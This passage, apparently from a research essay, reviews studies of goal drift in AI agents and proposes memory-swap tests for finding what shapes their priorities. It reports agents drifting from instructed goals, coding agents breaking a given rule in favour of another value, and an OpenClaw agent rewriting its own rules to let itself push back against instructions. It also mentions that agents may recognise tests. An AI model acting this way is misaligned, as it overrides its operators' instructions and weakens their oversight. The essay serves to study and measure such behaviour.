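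The effect of wording is a more serious objection. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflicted. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% of the time under a logically equivalent one. So if an assistant picks tests in 16 of 20 choices that share the same wording, the analyst has learned as much about the wording as about the assistant.

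### Goal drift and copied behaviour

Tests of goal drift raise a similar doubt, because an agent may move away from its goal without adopting another. In the original test, described in *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), agents ran a simulated investment fund. An agent instructed to minimize emissions might receive emails and news articles pressing it to maximize profits. The main drift score is the drop in the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

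In another version, agents pursued profit temporarily and then had to return to reducing emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted, as if the temporary aim had become permanent. To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, and most of the drift went away. When they instead kept the other messages and replaced the agents' own turns with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. The agents seemed to be copying the pattern of their earlier turns. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

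In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But several continued the drift when they took over a run in which the weaker GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from its goal. Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini kept fully to its goal once the prompt specified that the budget included stocks the fund already held. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered after taking over, so the effect depends heavily on the setting.

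An assistant with many stored notes about a workaround could keep using it by copying earlier steps, without preferring it to the alternatives. The notes would form a dense module in the graph in either case. Giving the assistant matched choices in an unfamiliar project with different tools would help separate habit from preference, because it would have no earlier steps to copy.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents with something close to a matched choice. Each agent handled 12 requests under a rule that favoured one value, while comments in the code supported the opposite one. They then swapped the two values. GPT-5 mini hardly drifted when told to put security first, but when told to put efficiency first, it broke the rule in favour of security in every run by the ninth request. By contrast, on a different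 pair of values, Grok Code Fast 1 gave up users' privacy for more useful data.

Each condition had only ten runs, and the comments may not have been equally persuasive in both directions, since a remark about lost accuracy is hard to make as forceful as a warning about legal penalties. Still, reversing the rule reveals an asymmetry that a trace graph could easily miss. In the privacy test, the two choices differed only in whether the agent wrote "True" or "False" in one place in the code, so graphs with tools as nodes could be identical for both.

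### Memories that change a choice

Unlike these experiments, *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* tests whether a stored memory can produce such a tendency. Its benchmark, MemDrift, has 105 scenarios that combine five personal traits, such as impatience and thrift, with seven professional fields. In one scenario, the agent remembers that its user skims novels and must merge a large product catalogue. The memory may lead it to choose a quick validation over a comprehensive one.

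The benchmark measures the share of critical settings that change to a worse value than the agent chose with no memories. Across eight models, this share was 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones of similar length and format. Some of the difference came from words shared by the memories and the tool's settings, such as "quick". When the researchers replaced each scenario's memories with ones written for another scenario about the same trait, which shared no such words with the settings, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. A trait described in one context can therefore affect decisions in another.

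The researchers also examined the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B just before it chose a setting. To find the direction in that activity that corresponds to impatience, for example, they instructed the model to be impatient, then to be the opposite, and subtracted the average activity in one case from the average in the other. Biased memories moved the activity further along this direction than neutral memories did. Shifting the activity back restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 calls that had drifted. The model apparently treated a description of the user's private habits much like an instruction.

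A graph alone would probably not have shown any of this. A note about skimming novels has little in common with notes about catalogues, so a similarity graph would place them far apart. A joint-retrieval graph would link it just as it would a neutral note. The trace contains the same tool call with one setting changed. The experiment revealed the effect because it kept the task fixed and swapped only the memories. It also showed that a small share of biased memories could cause nearly the maximum drift, so the size of a module is a poor guide to its influence.

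MemDrift revised its scenarios over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible, so its results show what can happen but not how often it does. Because each scenario is a single tool call, the results also don't show whether the tendency would last over weeks of work.

### An agent that rewrote its own description

Sometimes an agent records the change in plain words. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) describes an agent on OpenClaw, a platform for long-running agents. The agent's personality and rules of conduct are in a file called SOUL.md, which changed 14 times in 30 days. The agent made 12 of those changes itself. It deleted the phrase "eager to please", which it called "undignifying". It also gave itself the right to push back against instructions and rewrote its rules on compliance. It then asked whether these changes were growth or drift.

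Anyone can read 14 edits in a few minutes, and a graph measure probably could not do better. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), OpenClaw agents reread this file at every "heartbeat", the regular signal that wakes them. The file would therefore be a hub on both the first day and the thirtieth, like the settings file that agents read at the start of every session. Deleting three words would also barely change the file's embedding.

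A trace graph could help explain where an edit came from by linking it to what the agent had just read. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) put OpenClaw agents in a Moltbook environment and found that some models rewrote their files much more readily than others. Agents that started with a strongly safety-minded file mostly left it unchanged. An operator can prevent such edits, as *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) did by giving its agents no permission to change their own SOUL.md.

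The edits show that the agent's description of itself changed, but not that its choices did. To check this, the analyst can give the original and the edited file to copies of the same model and offer both the same choices. Restoring the original file may not undo the change if the agent's memories now support it. *Layered Mutability* (2026) sets out an experiment that restores the file, keeps the accumulated memories and calculates

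share remaining = drift after restoring the file / drift before restoring it

A value of 0 means restoring the file completely reversed the change, and a value of 1 means restoring it made no difference. The experiment measures drift by how much the text of the agent's answers changes, so differences in style also count as drift. According to the paper, the added memories, which are short technical answers, could by themselves make the agent's answers shorter. Counting matched choices would avoid this problem.

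### From a module to a test

Reading works less well when the evidence is spread over thousands of notes, and this is where a graph is most useful. Suppose module detection finds a stable group of 20 notes about testing, most of them written during other work. The module gives the analyst a specific prediction, that the assistant will favour testing when it has a choice. The analyst can then offer the same 20 matched choices to copies of the assistant with different memories. The results might be:

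| Memory available | Picks testing |
|---|---|
| All notes | 16 of 20 |
| All except the testing module | 9 of 20 |
| All except 20 comparable notes | 15 of 20 |
| None | 10 of 20 |

Here the assistant prefers testing, and the preference depends on the module. If the module made no difference, a gap as large as 16 to 9 in the module's favour would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The low score with no memory suggests that the preference wasn't already in the model. Adding the module to the empty store would show whether its notes alone are enough to produce the preference.

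If the assistant instead picked testing about half the time even with all its notes, the module probably reflects its past work or habits. If it still picked testing 16 times without the module, other notes may contain the same advice. If it did so with no memory at all, the preference most likely comes from the model's training.

Each step can fail. An agent may recognize the choices as a test, particularly if one option is obviously the approved one, so they are better placed among ordinary tasks. Some priorities may also never form a module. A few notes about a user's impatience could change many decisions while staying scattered around the edge of the graph, and an analyst who tests only the priorities the graph suggests would not look for them. No published study seems to have used both matched choices and memory swaps to test a priority suggested by an agent's graph.
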